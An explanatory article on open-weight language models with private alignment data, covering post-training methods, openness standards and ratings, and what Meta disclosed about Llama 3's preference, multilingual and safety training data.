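# Open-weight language models with private alignment data: reproducing and adapting their alignment

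## Open weights, open data and the training that aligns a model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The computation uses a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. An "8B" model has about 8 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the predictions fit the training text. The trained weights are saved in a file, which can be used without the training text.

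Some developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others publish it. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorts the published models into two groups. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, have weights that anyone can download and run. He calls models open source if their training data and code are published too, as they are for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models, which Lambert helped build. "Open source" also has a separate formal definition, and developers of such models often write "fully open" instead. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall between the two groups because NVIDIA releases much but not all of their data.

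*What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 model releases and classed 27 as open-weight and 14 as more open. The auditors chose which releases to include, so these counts don't show how common each group is overall. The audit also covered only pre-training, the first and largest part of a model's training, so a good rating doesn't show whether the developer published the data that taught the model to behave as an assistant. Some fully open projects publish those data too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for instance, describes a release that includes the example answers and preference pairs from the later stages of training.

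Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and read the intermediate numbers it computes. They control the exact input text, including the hidden markers around a user's message, which the operator of a closed model normally sets. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples, and share the result if the licence allows it. DeepSeek's MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, while Llama's licence adds conditions on naming and use.

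People who download only the weights cannot look up the training or run it again, because the weights file doesn't list the texts used. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Instella* that without the data and recipes, outsiders cannot fully reproduce a result, check whether test questions had slipped into the training text, or study the effect of choosing different data.

### From base model to instruct model

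The process that turns raw text into an assistant is easiest to follow when the developer has published all of it, as Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did in *Olmo 3* for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They first pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B produces the right name and then continues with text about senators, gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

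That further training is called post-training, and it turns a base model into an instruct model. It relies on a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's text begins and where the assistant's reply should start. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that these tokens typically first appear in post-training. The invented records below, all about a tenant's deposit, show what the data look like at each stage.

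| Stage | An invented record |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | A web page on renting: "Photograph every room before you hand back the keys." |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A request for a polite email asking a landlord to return a deposit, with a finished email as the answer |
| Supervised fine-tuning, refusal | A request for an email that imitates the landlord's bank and asks for her password, with the answer "I can't help with impersonating a bank, but I can help you write a formal claim for the deposit." |
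| Preference data | The request for a polite email with two candidate answers: a short, specific one marked as better and a rambling, threatening one marked as worse |
| Reinforcement learning | A request for the email in under 80 words, with a small program that counts the words and returns 1 or 0 |

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts with finished answers. The calculation is the same as in pre-training. For a prompt x and an answer y, training reduces −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives the answer, so the model tends towards the style of the examples. The SFT set for Olmo 3 Instruct has 2,152,112 prompts. Three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of these, or 5 per cent, and refusals have the same format as the other answers.

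Example answers show a model good replies but not worse ones, so developers also use preference data. In the method OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, people compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, trains on their choices. It gives each answer a score r, such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, and too much training against it makes answers worse in ways it doesn't measure. Developers therefore limit how far the model may drift from its starting point.

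Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from the end of SFT, the reference. In the notation of Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, slightly simplified, the loss for one pair of answers is

−log σ(β · Δ), with Δ = (log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)) − (log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)).

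Δ measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference. Before training, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δ rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

The rejected answers also matter. Ettinger and colleagues took good answers from a large Qwen model and poor ones from a very small Qwen model. More SFT on the good answers alone lowered the average score of a 7B development model from 70.3 to 64.5, probably because the model had already been trained on better answers. DPO on the same good answers, each paired with a poor one, raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9. So an outsider who obtained a developer's good answers but not the rejected ones might not be able to make up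 for the gap with more good answers.

Olmo 3 Instruct was trained with DPO on 259,922 prompts and then with reinforcement learning on 171,950. The reinforcement learning data consist of prompts and a way to score the responses. Programs compared mathematical results with a reference, ran code against tests and checked whether replies followed stated constraints, while another language model graded ordinary chat. This stage used no reward model trained on human preferences.

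In the 7B version, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. The safety score was 89.5 after SFT and 87.6 at the end of training. For this model at least, the measured safety behaviour was already present after SFT, and later training mostly changed other things.

Real pipelines don't always follow this order. Olmo 3 Instruct began its SFT from a checkpoint that had already gone through SFT for step-by-step reasoning, and its developers deliberately included instruction data in a late stage of base training. A downloaded base model may therefore already have been trained on some of its developer's instruction data. Because of this overlap, Barbero and colleagues define alignment data broadly, as any targeted data for steering behaviour or improving particular skills, wherever in training they appear.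 A narrower definition covers only the prompts, answers, preference judgements, safety examples and reward signals used in post-training.

### What sets alignment data apart

Alignment uses far less data than pre-training. Instella, a 3B model from the chip maker AMD, saw about 4.07 trillion tokens in its first pre-training stage. Its later SFT stage used 2.3 million pairs of instructions and answers, and the DPO stage after that used 0.76 billion tokens, roughly one five-thousandth of the first pre-training stage's total.

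Each item of alignment data costs more than an item of pre-training text, at least when people make it. Most pre-training text already exists, but somebody has to write each example answer, or read two candidate answers and choose between them. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human preference example costs about $1.30 in crowdworker pay, against one or two cents for a synthetic example, where one language model writes the candidates and another picks the winner. Lambert recalls that in the years after ChatGPT's release, open groups could not afford to spend on the order of $100,000 to $1 million on preference data.

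The share of handmade data has shrunk since then. Other models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen, generated much of the post-training data for Olmo 3. One reason is that synthetic data is cheaper, and it is not always worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models on equal dollar amounts of human and synthetic preference data, and the synthetic data did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000. It took $13,000 of human data to beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, and then only for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never did. A language model judged the comparisons, but it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The study covered only helpfulness and summarisation, so its results have little bearing on what a model should refuse.

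Alignment data differ most from ordinary text in their examples of refusal, because someone had to decide what the model should refuse. The fake bank email in the table is an easy case. A question about how such emails fool people is harder, since a security trainer and a fraudster might both ask it, and the answer in the training set determines how the model tends to respond. Tone also depends on such decisions. Lambert contrasts two replies to a person panicking about a presentation, in which one says to practise and stop overthinking and the other first acknowledges the stress. Neither reply is wrong, so whoever ranks them decides which tone the model learns.

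The Olmo 3 data show several such decisions. The team removed examples that mentioned other model developers, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. In the chat preference data, it capped the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers at 100 tokens, because the judging models rated long replies more highly. The cap lowered scores on mathematics tests at the DPO stage, but the team kept it because it preferred the shorter answers. An outsider with only the finished weights could see that the model writes briefly, but not whether anyone had intended it.

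The language of the data is another such choice, or sometimes an oversight. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists two limits of instruction tuning with human labellers: the labellers are not representative, and the data are almost entirely in English. In Olmo 3 Instruct's data, one collection, Aya, is labelled multilingual, and it provides just under 5 per cent of the SFT prompts and 2.5 per cent of the DPO prompts.

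### Reproducing a model and adapting it

Whether outsiders can reproduce a model depends on what they want to end up with. The strictest aim is to train a model with exactly the same weights. That takes the same data in the same order, the same training code and, in practice, the same hardware and software. Few people need to do this, since anyone can download an exact copy of an open-weight model.

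A more useful aim is to train a new model that answers and refuses as the original does, even on prompts that nobody thought to test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments on small models, repeating the post-training on the same base model gives nearly the same refusals, while a new pre-training run on the same data does not, even from the same random seed. A published base model therefore removes a large part of the difficulty, and the alignment data are much of what is still missing.

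The loosest aim is to reach similar benchmark scores by a different method. In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on synthetic data, and their model scored higher than Meta's instruct version on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers. This is an achievement, but a much weaker kind of reproduction, because two models can score alike on such a test and still differ in which dangerous requests they refuse.

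People who adapt a released model want to add something it lacks, such as fluency in a language it handles badly, without losing what it already does well. The usual method for a new language is continued pre-training on raw text, which risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. This loss can include the model's refusals. A team with the original alignment data could limit or reverse this loss by mixing the data into the new training or repeating the post-training afterwards. Without the data, it has to find a substitute. A team might still adapt the model well with no hope of reproducing the original in either of the stricter senses.

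Meta published the weights of Llama 3's instruct models but kept their alignment data private, which prompted Xu and colleagues to complain that this impedes the democratisation of AI and limits scientific research on alignment. If they are right, private alignment data make it harder for people to adapt a model to a new language, and for independent researchers to learn why a model behaves as it does. Either claim could be true without the other, and both depend on whether a substitute can be as effective as the missing data, which may vary by task.

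## Checking which training data a model release includes

Anyone who wants to replace missing alignment data first has to find out what is missing, and a model's announcement rarely makes this clear. A developer may call a model open after publishing its pre-training text but not its preference pairs, or the reverse. Checking the release one training stage at a time is slower than relying on the announcement, but it is reliable.

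### Going through a release

The check starts with one exact model, because models with the same family name can have quite different training. The next step is to list every stage the model went through: pre-training, SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and anything in between. If the developer started from another company's model, the list also includes that model's stages. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide for users of the European Open Source AI Index, warns that claims of full openness frequently leave out some of these stages.

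Then ask, for each stage, whether an outsider can download the data, rebuild them from a description, or only read a summary.

A download is only useful if the link works and the developer says which version it used. One participant in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a forum thread opened by juliaferraioli, gave examples of problems. The data for the chat model Pythia-Chat-Base-7B were stored behind Google Drive links, which can go dead. The documentation for OLMo 7B Instruct, an early Olmo model, listed two alignment datasets, Tulu 2 and UltraFeedback, but not their versions. The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, went offline after a copyright complaint, though copies still circulate.

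To rebuild a dataset, an outsider needs to know each source, when and where the developer retrieved it, and how the developer filtered it. Rebuilding can work for web text that is still online. It can also work for synthetic alignment data if the prompts and the model that wrote the answers are public, since anyone can run that model again and get similar answers. It works badly for human preferences, because an outsider would have to hire new people, who would make different choices even with the same instructions.

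A summary of the training data is often too vague to help someone reproduce or adapt a model's alignment. Dingemanse (2024) quotes Meta's description of the text used to train Llama's base model, "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", which doesn't name any sources from which an outsider could collect the data.

After the data, there are five other things to look for:

1. Training code, with the settings. Two teams with the same preference pairs can get different models if they train for different lengths of time or in a different order.
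2. Checkpoints, meaning copies of the weights saved along the way. The most useful is the base model, because without it nobody can repeat the post-training from the same starting point. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the European index lists the base model as "unspecified". A checkpoint from the end of SFT is useful too, since it allows outsiders to study preference training separately.
3. Reward models. If the developer used one and published it, outsiders can score new answers with it, even if they never see the human choices it learned from.
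4. Annotator guidelines, the instructions to the people who wrote or ranked answers. They show which behaviour the developer intended, which the weights alone don't.
5. Licences, which can differ between the weights, the code and each dataset. Many files have none. White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, cite a count in which 65 per cent of models and 72 per cent of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence.

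### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to assume that an "open" model comes with its training data. When Meta released a new open-weight model, Mark Zuckerberg described it correctly, but The New York Times called it "open-source", in quotation marks. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects that Meta released neither the raw data nor the details of how it processed them. He cites NVIDIA's Nemotron as a truly open model, although some of Nemotron's training data is also private.

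A permissive licence can similarly mislead, because an MIT or Apache licence on a weights file gives people rights over that file only. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) says that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report have a licence the initiative approves, but that this doesn't mean they meet its definition of open-source AI.

Model releases often include pre-training data or alignment data but not both, and open pre-training data are easy to mistake for open alignment data. Blankvoort notes that the fine-tuning data are often public while the base model's data are not. Tülu 3 405B, for example, has public post-training data but is built on a Llama base model, whose pre-training data are not public. For someone who wants to know why a model refuses a request, the post-training data are probably more useful. The web text used in pre-training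 would help them very little without the data used to train refusals.

NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron models show why it matters which earlier models a release was built on. The European index lists their starting point as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned with private data. Even if NVIDIA published every example it used, an outsider would still lack Meta's alignment data, and some of the models' refusals may come from Meta's training.

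### How the main yardsticks treat alignment data

Several organisations have turned checks like these into formal standards. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since the 1990s, released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what it calls data information, which must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This information must fully describe all the training data, including their origin, selection, labelling and filtering, and list the data that are public or available from third parties, including for a fee. The requirement covers alignment data, and the description of labelling would include at least the substance of the annotator guidelines.

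The definition calls for descriptions and lists, but the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* goes further and sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and redistribute. They must say where to find public data and data that others can obtain. They must describe in detail any data they cannot share, such as medical records. A preference dataset that a company owns and keeps secret by choice fits none of these classes well. But the document also requires developers to provide all training data they can legally share, so commercial secrecy doesn't seem to be a valid excuse.

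The initiative doesn't certify models. Volunteers tested the definition on existing models while the initiative was drafting it. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, but Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades model releases into three classes, based on 17 components. White and colleagues separate completeness (how many of a model's components are available) from openness (whether their licences are permissive), which people tend to confuse. According to LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2025), Class III, the lowest, requires the final weights and documentation, including a data card that describes the data. Class II adds the code for training and evaluation. Only Class I requires the training datasets, along with intermediate checkpoints and the code that prepared the data.

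The specification also lists what each class allows people to do. Class III is enough to "fine tune and align" a model, while reproducing a similar model takes Class I. By this standard, a team that only wants to adapt a model can do without the data. It is hard to tell from a Class II label which data a release includes, because the list of components has a single entry for datasets. A Class II model may come with all of its preference data or none.

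The European Open Source AI Index, run by language scientists, rates models on 14 dimensions of openness and is the most useful of the three for checking alignment data.

It scores the base model's training data separately from the chat version's. Dingemanse's comparison of BLOOMZ and Llama shows the benefit. The developers of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model from 2023, document its instruction data as a named public collection, xP3, while for Llama there is only a mention of over a million private human comparisons.

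A good data score on this index still needs checking, because any one of the four kinds of disclosure that Blankvoort distinguishes meets its standard: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A list of sources may be enough for a copyright holder looking for their own work, but developers can't train a model on it.

The standards can give different results for the same model. BLOOMZ is third in the index's August 2026 ranking, but the initiative's volunteers found that BLOOM, the model BLOOMZ builds on, would probably need a different licence to pass, because its current one restricts some uses. White and colleagues classify BLOOM as only "source-available" for the same reason. The index's ranking is more relevant to someone studying how instruction data shape a model, because the data are available to read.

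A single score for a model release can hide whether it includes the alignment data. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis rates pre-training and post-training data separately, then averages the two and adds the result to its other ratings, for a maximum of 18 points. By its published ratings, Olmo 3 gets 16 points and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 gets 12. If the Olmo team had withheld all of its post-training data and changed nothing else, Olmo 3 would still get 14 and rank above the Nemotron model, even though NVIDIA published a usable part of its alignment data.

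### Whether open-source AI must include the data

The initiative's decision to accept a description in place of some data set off a long argument. Critics say that openness without data means little. One contributor to juliaferraioli's thread calls weights the most inscrutable part of a model and argues that a company shouldn't get credit for openness by releasing only those. The contributor also cites an audit, possible only because the data were open, that found questions from several tests in public training sets. Another critic, in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, argues that if every copy of Llama's weights vanished, nobody outside Meta could make them again, whereas anyone could replace lost copies of the database program PostgreSQL by compiling its source code.

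Defenders reply that a duty to publish would exclude models whose training was entirely legal. The most careful version of this argument is a reply to the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of data information*. The EU, Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that let developers copy protected works for AI training. The EU's exceptions, which the writer knows best, don't let developers post those works online. So a developer could lawfully train on an ordinary web page marked "all rights reserved" but break the law by publishing the training set.

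Using only public-domain works doesn't solve the problem, because countries define the public domain differently. The earliest Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the United States but still protected in Germany under an 1892 treaty. The writer argues that copying only has to be legal where it takes place, while a published dataset has to be legal everywhere people can open it. The initiative also cites medical records and Indigenous knowledge as data that would be wrong or impossible to share, and says that a strict rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

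The two sides also disagree about whether anyone would use the data to retrain a model. The initiative's representative in the thread says people fine-tune existing models, and nobody rebuilds Olmo or Pythia just to check the result, which wouldn't be identical anyway. Juliaferraioli answers that people need to be able to rebuild a model even if few do so now, and that the rebuilt model should at least behave the same statistically. Others suggest spending the money on better open datasets instead of on a lower standard.

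How much the training data matters depends largely on what people want from a model. One participant in the initiative's discussion, who could never afford to retrain a 7B model, says the weights are the form he needs to modify one, but he would start to care about the data if he wanted to understand the model.

The copyright argument for withholding data is weaker for alignment data, since developers pay people to write or rank much of it, or generate it with a model. They may still withhold it because prompts from real users can contain private details, or because, as White and colleagues note, some companies forbid using their models' outputs to train other models. But a company that commissioned its own preference rankings could usually publish them.

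OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the Open Source Initiative's definition did not gain support and that the meaning of open source in AI is unresolved. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four non-binding labels, which include a name for each side's position. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the full training data. "Open Source AI" allows a description instead, but only for data that cannot legally or technically be shared. "Open Weights AI" requires the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" is the same but with restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the text, acknowledges that the exceptions are narrower than those in its own definition.

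### Releases of 2025 and 2026

The table applies the stage-by-stage check to six models. The Apertus entries come from its developers' technical reports, one of them as quoted in Falk's *What would it take for AI to be open?*. The data entries for the other models follow Artificial Analysis's ratings.

| Model | Pre-training data | Alignment data | Also worth knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | No specific sources named | No specific sources named | Permissive licence on the weights |
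| DeepSeek V3.2 | No specific sources named | No specific sources named | Only partial technical details of the training |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 (NVIDIA) | Summarised, with some sources named | Summarised, with some sources named | Builds on a Llama model that Meta had already aligned |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 (NVIDIA) | All sources described, over 1 trillion tokens downloadable | All sources described, a usable part downloadable | Software frameworks named, but no full training code |
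| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Rebuildable with published scripts | Example answers and preference pairs released with version 1.5 | Source code and intermediate checkpoints published |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Downloadable | Downloadable | Full training code published |

A team that wanted to reuse NVIDIA's alignment data would get far more from the smaller of the two Nemotron models, despite their similar names. Some of the smaller model's data is still withheld, so the team would have to work out what that part contained. If it included most of the refusals, even a large published part would be a poor guide to the model's safety training.

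Apertus's pre-training data come as scripts instead of one large file. That can be enough under the initiative's definition, but the scripts only work while the sources stay online. Its developers also scored some of their alignment data with an existing reward model, so anyone tracing the model's preferences to their origin would also have to look up that reward model's training data.

Releasing no training data is closer to the norm among the strongest open models. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) names Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8, all Chinese, among the leaders. In the European index, the earlier Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 rank below eightieth, while Apertus is second and Olmo fourth. Developers therefore tend to disclose the least about the alignment of the models that people most want to adapt.

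### Mozilla's count of sixteen releases

For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none shipped "the data recipe the OSI [Open Source Initiative] definition asks for".

However, the initiative has two definitions, and Mozilla's note under the finding lists the ten points of the older one, which is for software. These cover matters such as free redistribution, source code and discrimination against fields of use, and none of them mentions training data. A requirement for a data recipe can only come from the 2024 AI definition. The finding makes sense as a statement about data information, but a reader who checked it against the ten points would find no requirement that the models fail.

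The count depends as much on which models were included as on the definition. Tech.eu's account of Mozilla's report mentions Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Medium 3.5 as examples of capable open models, but that doesn't establish that they were among the sixteen counted. The Swiss model Apertus probably wasn't among them. In his introduction to the report, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its national model's weights, data and training code. If he is right, a count that included that model should have found at least one data recipe.

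A separate survey by the analyst firm RedMonk, *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, found a similar result. It applied the G7 labels to 40 models with downloadable weights. Half were Open Weights AI, half were Weights Available AI, and none qualified for either of the open-source labels. RedMonk left out Olmo and Pythia because they were not competitive with the models it tracks. Together the two counts are good evidence that popular open models don't come with their full training data, but they don't show that no open model does.

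The G7 labels are also weak evidence of whether a release includes alignment data, because they treat training data as a single item. A developer that published every preference pair but kept its web text private could get the same label as one that published neither.

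## What Meta published and withheld for Llama 3

Meta's Llama 3 is a good example of how much a developer can publish about its alignment data without releasing them. Meta disclosed the number of training rounds, the DPO settings and the share of each broad type of data, but not the prompts, answers or preference pairs.

### Two releases with similar names

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 in two sizes, 8B and 70B, each as a base model and an instruct model. Meta (2024) announced them in a blog post and promised a research paper. Llama 3.1 followed in July, with new 8B and 70B models, a 405B model and the paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper calls the models "Llama 3" throughout, but all its results are for Llama 3.1, so it is an unreliable source on the April models, including the 8B instruct model that Xu and colleagues used as a comparison in *MAGPIE*.

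Meta disclosed very little about the April alignment data. The model card, a page of basic facts published with the weights, lists unnamed public instruction datasets and "over 10M human-annotated examples". The blog post adds the training methods: SFT, rejection sampling (explained below), DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning.

The 10 million examples could be preference judgements, written answers or a mixture. In *Llama 3* (2024), an issue of his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert made a very rough estimate that the preference data cost about $10 million, assuming $4 per prompt and four turns per conversation. In the newsletter's *The state of post training 2025*, he puts human preference data at $5 to $20 per data point, at which 10 million separate judgements would cost $50 million to $200 million. Even $10 million is ten times the highest figure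 in the range that Lambert remembers open groups being unable to afford.

Meta's July model card for *Llama 3.1 8B* again mentions public instruction datasets, but now lists "over 25M synthetically generated examples" and gives no count of human ones. Meta still collected new human judgements in every round of training, according to the July paper. It dropped PPO after trying it again and finding that DPO needed less computing power for large models and gave better results, especially on instruction-following tests.

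### Six rounds of post-training

Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 in six rounds. Its description is mainly of the 405B model. A round has five steps:

1. Annotators chat with several of Meta's current models. At each turn two different models answer, and the annotator marks one answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. The annotator can then improve the preferred answer, either by editing it or by asking the model to revise it.
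2. Meta trains a reward model on all the preference data it has so far, leaving out pairs where the two answers were close in quality.
3. For each of the annotators' prompts, one of the best current models writes typically 10 to 30 new answers, and the reward model picks the best. This is rejection sampling.
4. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on the winning answers, along with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data.
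5. Meta trains the resulting model with DPO, mainly on the newest preference pairs, because their answers are most like the ones the model now writes.

At each training stage, Meta also trained several versions of the model with different data or settings and averaged their weights. The improved models then generated the answers for the next round.

Suppose a prompt asks for a polite email to a landlord about a deposit. The current model might write 20 emails, and the one with the highest score would go into the SFT data. Nobody has to write an email by hand, but the scores depend on choices people made earlier. Thomas Scialom, who led the post-training, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that the post-training used basically no human-written answers. That fits the main pipeline, though the paper mentions exceptions, such as the edited answers in step 1 and much of the safety data.

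For DPO, Meta set β to 0.1 and made two changes to the standard method. The first was to add 0.2 times the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, to keep that answer from becoming less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less likely. For example, if the chosen answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, Δ reaches 1.39, the same value as in the earlier example.

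The other change was to leave the chat template's special tokens out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so training would push their probability up and down at the same time. Meta had seen models repeat themselves or stop abruptly when the loss included these tokens.

### Why the final dataset would not be enough

An outsider can copy these settings but can't rerun the process, because much of the data came from models that Meta never released. Annotators compared answers from intermediate models, and rejection sampling used either the best model from the previous round or the one that was best at a particular skill.

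Some of these models were specialists. To make a coding expert, Meta took a copy of the model partway through pre-training, trained it on another trillion tokens, mostly code, and then aligned it. Meta used this expert to help collect annotations and to write answers to coding prompts. It made a multilingual expert in a similar way, using text that was 90 per cent multilingual. Meta's list of released models includes neither expert, nor any model from between the rounds.

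If Meta published all the data from the sixth and last round, an outsider could repeat that round's SFT and DPO, because Meta describes SFT as starting from the pre-trained model, whose weights are public. The outsider would have to guess which versions of the model Meta had averaged, but Chang and colleagues' experiments on small models suggest that the result would probably refuse much the same requests as the original. The outsider still couldn't repeat the earlier rounds, so they couldn't find out, for example, how different instructions to annotators in round two would have changed the model.

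Some of the data also suit only the model they were made for. To discourage Llama 3.1 from making things up, Meta took passages from the pre-training text, had the model write a question about each, and sampled several answers. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta added a refusal to the training data. These refusals match the gaps in that model's knowledge, so training another model on them might teach it to decline questions it could answer. An outsider would need to make a new set for each model and, without Meta's pre-training text, use other passages.

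Data for the smaller models are easier to imitate. Scialom says Meta used its largest model for annotation and passed the benefits to the smaller ones. Meta found that the 8B and 70B models improved markedly when trained on a larger model's output. Outsiders can download the final 405B model and use it in the same way, but they cannot download the earlier versions that wrote the original data.

The 405B model didn't improve when Meta trained it on its own coding answers, and sometimes got worse. Meta therefore tested the generated programs, showed the model its errors and kept only the dialogues whose final program passed. The model got about 20 per cent of the solutions wrong at first but corrected them after this feedback. An outsider with a capable model and enough computing power could do the same without private human data.

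### The published statistics

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the following shares for the preference data and the SFT data:

| Category | Share of preference comparisons | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% |
| Code | 6.93% | 14.89% |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 3.01% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% |
| Exam-like questions | No separate figure | 8.14% |
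| Long context | No separate figure | 0.11% |

Most of the human judgements were about general English conversation. Code, reasoning and tool use make up a much larger share of the SFT data than of the judgements, perhaps because programs and models can check many of those answers. "General English" covers factual questions, precise instructions and conversations where the model has to keep to a given role, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much there is of each.

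A category's share of the SFT examples can differ from its share of the tokens, because examples vary in length. Long-context examples make up only 0.11 per cent of the examples but roughly 5 per cent of the tokens, since they average about 38,000 tokens each. Multilingual examples are shorter than average and make up about 1.9 per cent of the tokens.

Meta gives no total for either column. The totals can't be worked out from the model card's 25 million synthetic examples, because Meta repeated some sources several times in the final mix and used only part of others. The SFT column also covers only what Meta calls its "helpfulness" mix and leaves out the safety examples, whose number Meta doesn't give.

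### The multilingual data

Llama 3.1 officially supports seven languages besides English: German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta's multilingual SFT data came from four kinds of source:

- 44.2 per cent came from datasets for other language tasks, which Meta rewrote as conversations. It names some public sources, including the question sets exams-qa and Conic10k, and parallel texts (the same text in two languages) from GlobalVoices and Wikimedia.
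- 34.6 per cent was translated reasoning data, mainly mathematics problems. Meta otherwise tried to avoid machine translation, which can produce unnatural language and carry over English-speaking culture, but the language in these problems was simple enough to translate well.
- 18.8 per cent came from rejection sampling. Before the reward model chose an answer, Meta checked that its language and script matched the prompt, so that a question in Hindi typed in Latin letters wouldn't get an answer in Devanagari.
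- 2.4 per cent was human annotations from linguists and native speakers.

Multilingual data make up 3.01 per cent of the SFT mix, and human annotations are 2.4 per cent of that, or about 0.07 per cent of the whole mix. That is roughly one example in 1,400, or one in 10,000 for each language if Meta divided them evenly.

This calculation assumes that both percentages count examples and describe the same multilingual data, but Meta confirms neither assumption. The share of examples with human-written answers may be even lower than 0.07 per cent, since the annotations consist mostly of prompts. The share with human-written prompts is higher, at about 0.64 per cent, because the rejection-sampled answers were also generated from such prompts.

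Nearly 79 per cent of the multilingual SFT data came from existing datasets or translated problems. Another team could assemble similar data, but not an exact copy, because Meta doesn't list every source or publish the template it used for parallel texts. The small amount of human writing also suggests that the private data are less of an obstacle here. Those human examples could still have a large effect, though, and nobody outside Meta can measure it by removing them and retraining the model.

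The multilingual preference data would be harder to replace than the multilingual SFT data, because they make up a larger share of their dataset and came from people comparing answers. The multilingual preference conversations averaged 1.8 turns, compared with 4.1 for the English ones, so the reward model probably learned less about long conversations in other languages.

### The safety data

People contributed more to the safety data than to the rest of the SFT data. Meta says it mainly used human-generated data from outside vendors, but found errors and inconsistencies in that data, particularly where its policies were subtle. It built AI tools to help check the annotations and concluded from its experiments that data quality mattered more than quantity.

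The data include adversarial prompts, which are meant to elicit a harmful answer, and borderline prompts, which resemble them but should get a helpful reply. In one published adversarial prompt, the user asks how to hack voting machines to help a candidate. In a borderline one, the user asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend who always acts like the main character. A model trained only to refuse adversarial prompts might also refuse borderline ones, so Meta measured how often the model broke its safety policy and how often it refused harmless requests.

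Meta also used models to generate more adversarial prompts, for example by altering existing ones to fit new kinds of attack. It wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and rewrote older examples to match. The safety examples went into both SFT and DPO, in proportions that depended on model size. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B to be comparably safe, so the exact proportions for one size would be wrong for another. Meta published neither the proportions nor the text of the tone guideline.

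Meta found that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, and that some languages needed more safety data of their own than others. It doesn't say which languages needed more, or how much data each one got. A team adding a new language therefore knows that it will probably need safety examples in that language, but not how many.

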